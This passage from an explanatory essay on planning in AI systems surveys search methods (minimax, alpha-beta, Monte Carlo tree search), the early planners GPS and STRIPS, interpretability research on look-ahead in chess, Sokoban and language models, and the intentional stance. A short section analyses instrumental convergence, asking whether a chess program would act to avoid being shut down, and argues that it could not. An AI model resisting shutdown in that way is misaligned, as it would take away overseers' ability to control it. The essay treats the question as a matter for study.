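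A program without a scoring rule can still play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy, usually won in four or five moves, and wrote of its "utter purposelessness".

### Minimax

A scoring rule by itself is a poor guide, because the opponent replies. *Minimax* takes the replies into account by assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black has one reply that leads to a position worth +5 to White and another that leads to −3. After B, Black's replies lead to +1 and +2. Black would answer A with the reply worth −3 and B with the reply worth +1, so the value of White's choice is

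max(min(5, −3), min(1, 2)) = max(−3, 1) = 1

and the program plays B. It gives up the chance of +5 because it assumes that Black will not allow it. Against a beginner who might overlook the better reply, A could be the stronger choice.

The program looks further ahead by planning in the strict sense. It extends the tree with more moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works back to the current position, taking the minimum score wherever Black moves and the maximum wherever White moves.

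The scores are unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, White seems to be nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore proposed following captures and checks until the position was fairly quiet. He also proposed ignoring moves that looked pointless. Even so, a program can't detect a checkmate one move beyond the point where its search stops.

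### What alpha-beta pruning skips

A program can often find the minimax value without examining the whole tree. Suppose it examines B first and finds that B guarantees +1. It then examines the reply to A worth −3. Black can limit White to −3 or less after A, so A is worse than B, and the program skips the reply worth +5. This method is called *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha is the best result White can already guarantee, beta is the equivalent for Black, and the program abandons a branch once the branch's value cannot fall between them.

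The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves and replies. If it had looked at the reply worth +5 first, it would still have had to look at the other one. Starting with A would also have saved nothing, because both replies to B are better for White than −3.

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives the smallest number of final positions that any method must examine to be certain of the minimax value. With w choices at each turn and an even number of turns d, it is

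2w^(d/2) − 1

In the small tree, w and d are both 2, so the program needs to evaluate three of the four positions. With ten choices at each of six turns, it needs to evaluate 1,999 out of 1,000,000. In the best case, alpha-beta lets a program look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

Strong programs come close to this by searching one turn deep, then two, then three, and so on. Each search stores the best moves it finds, and the next search tries those moves first. According to Plaat, the first move these programs try is the best one in more than 90% of positions. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined look-ahead with a scoring rule.

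### Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, players surround territory with stones, and programmers never found a quick rule for scoring positions that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess. From 2006, Go programs improved sharply with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples lines of play instead of examining every move. DeepMind combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. A later program, AlphaZero, used a similar search for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

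The search builds its tree one position at a time, repeating four steps hundreds or thousands of times before each move. The first is *selection*. Starting from the present position, the program follows moves through the part of the tree it has already built. At each position s, it takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result so far of the lines in which the program tried move a from position s, as seen by the player whose turn it is at s. P(s,a) is the probability that a neural network gave to move a before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a from s, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has tried less often.

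When selection reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it to the tree (*expansion*). It then estimates who will win from there, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win (*evaluation*). Finally, it carries the estimate back along the line of moves (*back-up*), updating the averages and counts and reversing the sign at each turn, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

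Suppose that only moves X and Y are possible, c is 1, and the search has tried them 16 times in all, so √N(s) is 4.

| | Move X | Move Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the network, P | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Times tried, N | 14 | 2 |
| Average result, Q | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value of the formula | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Although X has done better so far, the program tries Y next because it has tried Y less often. If the new line scores −0.5, the average for Y falls to −0.10. The formula then gives 0.41 for X and 0.16 for Y, so the program goes back to X. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

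Averaging still takes account of the opponent's best reply, as minimax does, because the search also uses the formula to choose the opponent's moves and so returns most often to the replies that are worst for the player. If it tried the two replies to move A from the earlier example equally often, their average would be +1. Once it has tried the reply worth −3 nine times and the other once, the average is −2.2, close to the minimax value of −3.

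### What the networks supply

The *policy network* supplies P, an estimate of which moves are worth trying, and the *value network* estimates who will win. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. To evaluate a position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end.

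AlphaZero uses a single network to produce both move probabilities and value estimates, and it starts with only the rules of the game. It plays against itself and adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to the choices its search made, and the value estimates come closer to the results of the games. Its programmers don't give it piece values, such as nine pawns for a queen. Its only information about success comes from the rule that determines who has won a finished game.

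Researchers have also looked for look-ahead inside such networks, but here a separate search program provides it.

Both Shannon's design and AlphaZero mix computed and cached values. Suppose a programmer reverses the rule for finished games, so that the player who gives checkmate loses. Both programs would immediately start to avoid giving checkmate whenever their search found it. But Shannon's program would still favor positions where it had more queens, because its scoring rule would still give nine points for each. AlphaZero's network would still give high values to positions that used to lead to a win, until further training changed it. This is similar to a rat that avoids spoiled food when it can see it but still presses the lever that delivers it.

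### Programs that store subgoals

The General Problem Solver (GPS), an early program, broke problems into parts, which minimax and Monte Carlo tree search don't do. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) explain its main method, *means-ends analysis*, with the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know that the parent needs one. The parent can tell them by telephone, so making a phone call becomes a goal on the way to getting the son to school.

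GPS works the same way. It compares the present situation with its goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't yet perform the operation, it sets a new goal of making it possible.

In one example, GPS has to turn the logical statement "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It first detects that R is on the wrong side and swaps the two halves. It then detects an "if" where there should be an "or". The first rule it finds for changing this would require removing the "if" first, so GPS rejects that subgoal as no easier than its current goal. A second rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and a final swap completes the proof. GPS sets up 16 numbered goals along the way, and its record shows which goal each one serves.

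Newell and his co-authors point out that no chess or checkers program written by then made essential use of this principle of replacing a goal with easier ones.

STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, applied means-ends analysis to a more complicated world. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, note that a simple list or grid is usually enough to describe the state of a game, whereas a robot needs many facts about rooms, doors and boxes. STRIPS describes each action by what must be true before it, which facts it makes true, and which facts it may make false. It assumes that everything else stays the same. Otherwise, the program might have to prove after every step that the boxes the robot had not touched were still in place.

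Nilsson and Fikes work through a small problem in which a robot is at place a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. To push C away from c, the robot must first be at c. STRIPS puts this condition at the front of a list that ends with the main goal. Going to c meets the condition, so STRIPS removes the condition from the list and plans the push, leaving C's destination open. Pushing B requires the robot to be at b. If the robot pushed C to b, the robot would also end up at b, so STRIPS fills in b as C's destination. The finished plan is to go to c, push C to b, and push B to k.

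Being at c is an *explicit subgoal* because the program stores it as an item and works on it when a later step requires it. In a retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson wrote that research on automatic planning relied for many years on STRIPS's way of representing problems.

### Winning a queen "in order to" give mate

A search program can behave as if it had subgoals without storing any. For example, Black's queen might guard a square where White could otherwise give checkmate. If White captures the queen, White can mate on the next move whatever Black does. The search finds that the capture leads to a score of about 200 and every other move to 3 or less, so the program takes the queen.

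A commentator would say that the program took the queen in order to give mate. This is a good explanation, because the program chose the capture for the mate it had found further along that line. It would make the same move if a programmer set the queen's value to zero, so the nine points for the queen were not the reason.

Yet during the search, the computer's memory holds only positions, moves and scores. Nothing in it represents winning the queen as something to achieve, the way an item in STRIPS represents being at c. Capturing the queen is an *implicit subgoal*, a step towards the goal that an observer can identify but that the program does not represent as a target. Shannon uses the same language of purpose for the opposite case, writing that the machine will readily sacrifice a queen "in order to" win more material later or give checkmate, as long as the whole combination lies within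 its search.

An implicit subgoal also involves no commitment in Bratman's sense. After Black's reply, the program searches again, and if it finds something better than the mate it was heading for, it switches without having to abandon a plan. Many programs keep results from earlier searches, including the best move found in a position, but they use that move mainly to decide what to examine first, and a deeper search can replace it.

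If the mate is too far ahead for the program's search to reach, the program may still take the queen, but now because the queen is worth nine points. The programmer chose that value because queens help to win games. The program has no access to that reason, so it may take a queen even when this allows Black to give checkmate just beyond the end of its search.

Chess programs can be designed with explicit subgoals. Paulander, in *Hector*, describes a system for simple endgames that has one part for promoting a pawn to a queen and another for giving checkmate with the queen. Control passes from the first part to the second with a delay of one move. An ordinary search program would also promote the pawn and then give mate, but nothing in it would change when it moved from one task to the other.

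### The program that wanted its queen out early

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful, because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett noted that the program contained no explicit statement that the queen should come out early.

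In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what could make such a description true. The program might set up the goal while it is running, even though nobody wrote it into the code. For example, it might have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which usually arise early in the game. Cummins finds this case boring because the subgoal is then explicit.

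The tendency could instead come from the order in which the program considers its pieces. It might start with the weaker ones and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move with them. If its criteria for a good move favour aggression, few opening moves will qualify, and it will reach the queen too soon. The opponents could also be the cause. Perhaps the program's clumsy attempts to control the centre let good players attack its knights, which only the queen can then defend. In that case, Cummins says, early queen moves are really the opponent's goal.

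Finally, the program might contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. Even then, Cummins denies that the program *thinks* it should do so. The programmer holds that belief. The program carries out the instruction but cannot use it in reasoning or check it against evidence. Similarly, a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching.

Shannon's scoring rule could produce the same tendency in another way. Suppose each side has moved its king's pawn forward two squares. If White now brings the queen out to h5, at the edge of the board, White will have 39 moves available next turn. If White instead develops the king's knight to f3, as most players would prefer, White will have only 27. At 0.1 points a move, the difference is worth 1.2 points, more than a pawn. A program that looked only one move ahead would therefore choose the queen move over the knight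 move, although the rule has no term for bringing the queen out.

When a checkmate lies within the search, the program seems to represent its main goal. It contains a representation of a future position in which Black is mated, marked with a high score, and this representation helps to cause the moves that bring the position about. Cummins's distinction between carrying out a rule and representing it raises a doubt here too, because the scoring rule is itself an instruction that the program carries out, but in this case the doubt seems mistaken.

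In the opening, however, the search usually doesn't reach checkmate. Shannon's program then compares predicted positions by their pieces, pawns and available moves. Nothing in this calculation stands for winning, so at that stage winning is the program's design objective but not a goal it represents. AlphaZero's value network, by contrast, estimates the final result from the first move onwards, so AlphaZero arguably represents winning throughout the game.

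### The scope of the goal

A person who wants to win a chess game has reasons to do many things besides playing good moves, such as getting enough sleep and keeping the lights on. A chess program would also fail to win if someone switched it off halfway through, so it might seem to have a reason to prevent this.

A chess program has no reason to avoid being switched off, because its search tree contains only chess positions. Shannon defines a position by where the pieces are, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. Being switched off is not a position, so the scoring rule cannot give it a value. The program compares only legal moves, and it does not predict that any of them will affect its power supply. It therefore forms no explicit or implicit subgoal of staying on, however far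 ahead it looks.

Programs do contain code that deals with the outside world. In Plaat's example, the program repeats its search, going one step deeper each time, until time runs out or someone presses a key. But the key press only stops the search and isn't an event in the search tree, so the program can't choose a move in order to make a key press less likely.

A programmer could add the missing state by including an option in the tree for the opponent to switch the program off at any turn, and scoring this as a loss. Minimax would then assume that the opponent always takes this option, so every move that didn't end the game immediately would score as a loss. To protect itself, the program would also need an action that it predicts will stop the switch from working, and chess has no such move.

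A goal and a powerful search are therefore not enough for instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals will share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation. The agent must also be able to represent its own shutdown and predict that something it can do would affect whether it is shut down.

Making a chess program stronger does not widen the range of things it can do. A faster computer would let it examine more positions, but only chess positions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Under this scheme, a program can play better than any human and still have almost no generality.

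In this respect, a chess program is almost the opposite of *E. coli*. The program can predict many of its own moves, and it predicts their effects on the board perfectly because the rules of chess determine them. The bacterium predicts nothing, but it acts in an open world, where poisons, viruses and other bacteria can affect it even if its receptors don't detect them. Its actions also affect its survival, whereas a chess program that loses a game can start another.

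The bacterium also keeps sensing its surroundings, and would detect a change within seconds if it swam into poorer water. The program gets information about the physical board only when someone enters it. If a player accidentally knocked a rook onto the next square and nobody entered the change, the program would keep calculating from the old position.

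## Neural networks that plan without a search program

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with search. It still plays well with the search switched off, when the network processes the position once and plays the move it gives the highest probability. A program that plays this way has reached a rating of more than 2600 on the website Lichess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, place this rating clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

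The network learned from moves that an earlier version had chosen using search, but nobody programmed it to look ahead. It might have learned to work out what follows from a move, or it might have learned a vast number of patterns, such as that a knight attacking two valuable pieces at once is usually well placed. A network that only recognised patterns would have a policy but would not be planning.

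The quality of its play doesn't show whether the network looks ahead or relies on patterns. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested a newer Leela network on puzzles that end in checkmate, again without search. It solved 99.6% of the mates in one move, 89.0% of the mates in three and 70.7% of the mates in five. A network that looked ahead might well make more mistakes in longer lines, but one that relied on patterns might also do worse, because the clues to a distant mate are less obvious. Researchers have therefore examined what happens inside the networks.

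### Probes and patching

Leela's network has 15 layers. Each takes in a large set of numbers, called *activations*, and turns it into another set for the next layer. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it has stored about a particular square after a particular layer.

A *probe* is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact, but the network may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the model needs no plan to count in twos.

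*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail. They copy the activations at one place from the second run into the first, then let the first run finish. If the output changes, the network used something stored at that place. In a related method, *ablation*, researchers set part of the network to zero and see what it can no longer do.

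### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues used probes and patching on Leela. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move in a line is the one a player makes after the opponent's first reply. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a much smaller network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve the easier ones. They also kept only puzzles where the opponent's reply was fairly easy to predict, which left about 22,500.

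For patching, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn. They chose changes that made the winning move a bad one but barely affected the smaller network's choice. They then patched one square at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move. If its probability is p, the log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

After the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square they had changed and the one where the first move lands. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

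The network can also move this information between squares through its *attention heads*. One head in the twelfth layer often copies it from the third move's square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time". When they cut that single connection, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

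Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. The team blocked information from flowing out of the square where the piece making the third move would land, but only in the heads for that type of piece. This lowered the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the same flow in the heads for other types of piece made little difference, so the network seems to use what that particular piece could do from its future square.

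A probe given the first move predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

These results come from positions chosen to make look-ahead likely. The 92% would be impossible in ordinary positions where the third move depends on which of several replies the opponent picks. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move was a sacrifice. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, where cutting the single connection mattered less than cutting the rest of that head, so Leela may have a special mechanism for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares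 different lines.

### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether Leela considers more than one line. The experiment used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each starting a different line. Leela gave each move a probability of about half. When Cruz patched the square of the third move in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the *other* line. One would expect this if the network compared where the two lines lead, and it is the best evidence so far that Leela's look-ahead affects a choice between alternatives.

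Cruz also found traces of later moves. Probes could predict the seventh move's square better from Leela than from a random network, though with low accuracy. The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth and seventh when the moves fall into a similar pattern of squares. This reuse suggests that Leela has not memorised a separate trick for each length of line. But the head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and in puzzles where the first three moves all land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

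Probes find information about the opponent's moves, yet patching the squares of those moves hardly affects Leela's choice when the player's own moves don't use the same squares. This is surprising, because a planner's choice should depend heavily on the opponent's reply, as it does in minimax. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

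Lin and colleagues traced how the newer Leela network arrives at each candidate move. They trained an additional model to break the activations into *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a knight or a square that a rook defends. They then suppressed features one at a time to find the 100 that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their combined features. When the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was below 2%. The network therefore seems to assess rival moves largely in parallel, unlike a search program that examines them in turn.

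In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake partly to a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the mate. When they suppressed this feature, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They think the network had put too much weight on defence.

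No minimax program with Shannon's scoring rule could make this mistake, but Leela's network seems to weigh the mate against other factors. The network finds so many mates in one that the mistake is rare, but it suggests that any look-ahead the network does is mixed with rules of thumb.

### A Sokoban agent that revises its routes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Researchers call the network model-free because its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its actions would do. It does three rounds of internal computation before each step.

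Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the team drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from the agent to the boxes and from the boxes to the targets.

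The evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes mainly from watching these arrows change. In one example, the agent first marks an obvious route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the first is blocked. In another, it changes which target a box is meant for. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them. In a more systematic test, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, and the plans that the probes decoded became steadily more accurate during the wait. Extra time also helps the agent solve more puzzles, and this benefit appeared at about the same stage of training as the plans.

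To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the activation pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

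| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the agent's normal choice. But the learned patterns did much better, especially in the third layer. In the examples the team shows, the decoded plan also switches to the long route, which suggests that the agent behaves differently because its plan has changed.

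The agent appears to build several routes at once, extending some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Searching from both ends saves work, and it suits Sokoban, where the targets are visible from the start. Working backwards is harder in chess, because checkmate can take an enormous number of forms.

"Model-free" describes how the designers built the agent, not what it learned. If the agent predicts where a push will send a box before making it, it still has a world model, spread through the network that chooses its moves. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different architecture and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether such agents learn to plan in less orderly environments.

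### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, sometimes plans possible rhymes before writing the second line of a couplet, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

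When the team suppressed these features and added one for "green", the model became likely to end the line with "green" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, adding features for a chosen word made the model end on that word 70% of the time. The model also changed the rest of the line to suit the new ending. The team found such features in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method misses some of the features.

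Hanna and Ameisen used this finding to define planning more strictly. A model plans for a word only if an inner representation of that word causes the model to write it later (*forward planning*) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (*backward planning*). They tested the definition on Qwen-3, a family of models whose inner workings anyone can study. Given the start of a sentence about someone who handles financial records, a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

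Suppressing the features for words such as "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them corrected many mistakes. To check whether these features promote "an" directly, simply because the two words go together, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test while holding all the other features fixed. This made the effect much weaker, so the effect depends largely on intermediate steps in the network.

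In couplets, the Qwen models showed little backward planning. Changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme did not prepare for it any better than the original words did. In most cases the model seemed to write the second line without planning for the rhyme until near the end, and then use the first line to determine the rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model occasionally prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

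Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes can be misleading. They tested models from three families, and in the largest of each, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but got the rhyme from the earlier word.

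Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between smaller models. A feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break in Gemma2 9B, but the corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not. Even for Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui's test covers only forward planning, because they measured whether the rhyme changed, not whether the earlier words in the line led up to it.

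Most of these models are small compared with the best models of late 2026. Planning increased with size within the Qwen family, so its absence from these models is weak evidence that larger ones don't plan.

### Are these only heuristics?

At the line break, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B can fairly be described as using only heuristics, with some of the information they compute happening to correlate with a good plan. The Sokoban agent can't be described this way, because changing its plan information reliably sends it along a particular route, which would not happen if that information were merely correlated with the plan.

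A more careful sceptic would accept that the information affects the choice but deny that it is a prediction. For example, Leela might have learned that giving up a knight is good when a rook could reach an open square near the enemy king. Patching that square would then worsen the choice of first move, even if the network never represented a sequence of moves. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't rule out "sophisticated pattern matching".

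The more of a network's behaviour a supposed heuristic has to explain, though, the more it resembles look-ahead. In Leela, it would have to apply at several distances, account for what a piece could do after it had moved, and compare lines of play. In the Sokoban agent, it would have to produce connected routes that improve while the agent waits. A network that does all this is planning at least to some extent, even if it also uses shortcuts.

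There is less reason to think that better play always comes from looking further ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at whatever skill level the user sets. Raising the level made the network rely more on later layers, but this shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one. This is only indirect evidence, since a later layer need not correspond to a later move.

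Psychologists change the value of an outcome in experiments with rats, but none of these chess and Sokoban experiments did so. If the rules were changed so that giving checkmate lost the game, Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, would presumably keep favouring checkmate for a time. It may compute where a line of moves leads when it chooses a move, but its training has already fixed which endings count as good.

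### What would count as a represented subgoal?

STRIPS stores subgoals such as "robot at c" as items in a list, so anyone can read them. To show that a trained network has a subgoal, a researcher has to establish three things. First, some internal state represents an intermediate outcome before it happens. Second, changing that state changes the steps that lead to the outcome. Third, the state depends on the further goal, so that it disappears or changes when the intermediate outcome would no longer help.

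Leela's look-ahead probably doesn't meet this standard. In the puzzle with the knight, the future move that the network represents is the checkmate, which is the final goal rather than a step towards it. The first move is a step towards it, but the network can play that move without holding it as a target. The network also keeps nothing from one turn to the next, because the version that Jenner and colleagues studied takes only the current position as input. If it represents the rook's move again after the pawn has captured the knight, it has worked the move out afresh.

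The model's representation of "rabbit" comes closer to being a goal. It stands for an ending that the model has not yet written, and changing it changes the words that lead up to that ending. It also serves a further goal, since the line has to rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the sound of "grab it" activate the features for "rabbit", so the third condition also seems to hold, at least in that couplet.

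The Sokoban agent may be the best candidate because its plans cover many steps. To push a box to the right, the agent must first get to the box's left side. When Bush and colleagues changed a box's planned route, the agent usually walked to the squares it needed to push from and pushed the box along the new route. The agent also revises blocked routes, which suggests that its plan depends on whether the plan will work. A direct test would be to move a target after the agent has planned a box's route there but before the agent has touched the box. If the planned pushes are subgoals, the arrows should soon lead to the new position, and the agent should walk to a different side of the box.

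## Attributing goals by predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as if it had that goal is a good way to predict its behaviour. On this view, we can attribute a goal to a system without looking inside it, whereas Bush and colleagues had to look inside the Sokoban agent to find its plans. The system need not represent the goal, so Dennett's account is more permissive than Okasha's.

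### Three ways to predict what something will do

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises Dennett's three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer relies on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

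The physical stance predicts a stone's behaviour best. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that saying a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" predicts that it will come down, but not that it will follow a parabola.

A thermostat is a borderline case. From the design stance, it turns the heating on when the temperature drops below 20°C. From the intentional stance, it wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that the room is too cold. The two descriptions are about equally simple and make the same predictions, so the intentional description adds nothing.

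Taking the intentional stance towards a bacterium leads to some wrong predictions. An observer who assumes that *E. coli* wants food will correctly predict that it swims towards sugar. But the observer will also expect the cell to swim towards glycerol, which it can live on, and expect Adler's mutants to ignore galactose, which they can't use, and both predictions are wrong. The observer could explain the mutants' behaviour by adding that they mistakenly believe galactose will feed them, but would know to add this only after seeing the result. Someone who knew which receptors the cell has could have predicted both results. The design stance, with natural selection in place of a designer, is therefore a better way to predict what the bacterium will do.

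The intentional stance is most useful for a chess program. An observer could in principle predict its next move by working through the code by hand, but asking what a good player would do to win is much quicker. This also works for a program that doesn't search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well by itself. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The intentional stance therefore does not distinguish a network that plans from one that only recognises patterns.

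### Why "it maximises some utility function" is empty

Researchers who want to make Dennett's idea precise usually represent a goal by a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number. A system maximises the function if it always chooses the option with the highest expected number. Without further restrictions, however, every system maximises some utility function. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action, we can define

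U(h, a) = 1 if the system does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

For any system, we can write a utility function that gives the highest possible score to whatever the system does. Grace (2021) illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function assigns 1 to the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. Nobody could use this function to predict the next twitch, because they would already have to know the twitch to write the function down.

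An even simpler function gives every outcome a zero. All actions are then equally good, so any behaviour at all is optimal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that the problem remains when the goal has to single out one behaviour as best. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system both a goal and a belief about its environment, and the system tries to maximise the chance of reaching the goal at least once. They prove that for any behaviour without randomness, some combination of goal and belief makes it the only optimal one. For example, the observer can say that the system believes it will have no chance of reaching the goal if it ever acts differently. The observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, so watching it for longer would not help.

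Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so an AI system need not be goal-directed just because we can describe it that way. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted this argument but thought it left out the fact that only some systems are worth describing as maximisers.

### Simple functions over outcomes

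Fernandez imagines sending someone a program that predicts the behaviour of a twitching robot. One program prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one that scores highest on a utility function made up for the robot. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot is not goal-directed. Describing a chess program in terms of a goal, however, saves the observer a great deal of work in predicting its moves.

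Shah replied that many people predict their laptop best by treating it as having goals, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to defining goals by what is convenient for a particular observer. It is less of a problem for Fernandez's other suggestion of comparing the lengths of the shortest programs that predict the behaviour. The choice of programming language changes those lengths by at most a fixed amount.

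Length alone can't favour a goal-based description by very much, though. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description can include a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. The mechanical description therefore never has to exceed the goal-based one by more than the length of that program. They suggest also considering how long a description takes to run.

Another restriction is to let the utility function depend only on outcomes, not on actions. Suppose a mouse stands at a fork, and an experimenter puts cheese on the left or the right at random, where the mouse can see it. If the function depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, then the mouse either prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care. The first preference predicts that the mouse will turn towards the cheese, whichever side it is on. A mouse that always turns left would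 rule out the first two preferences, although it maximises a function that rewards turning left.

### A score for the mouse

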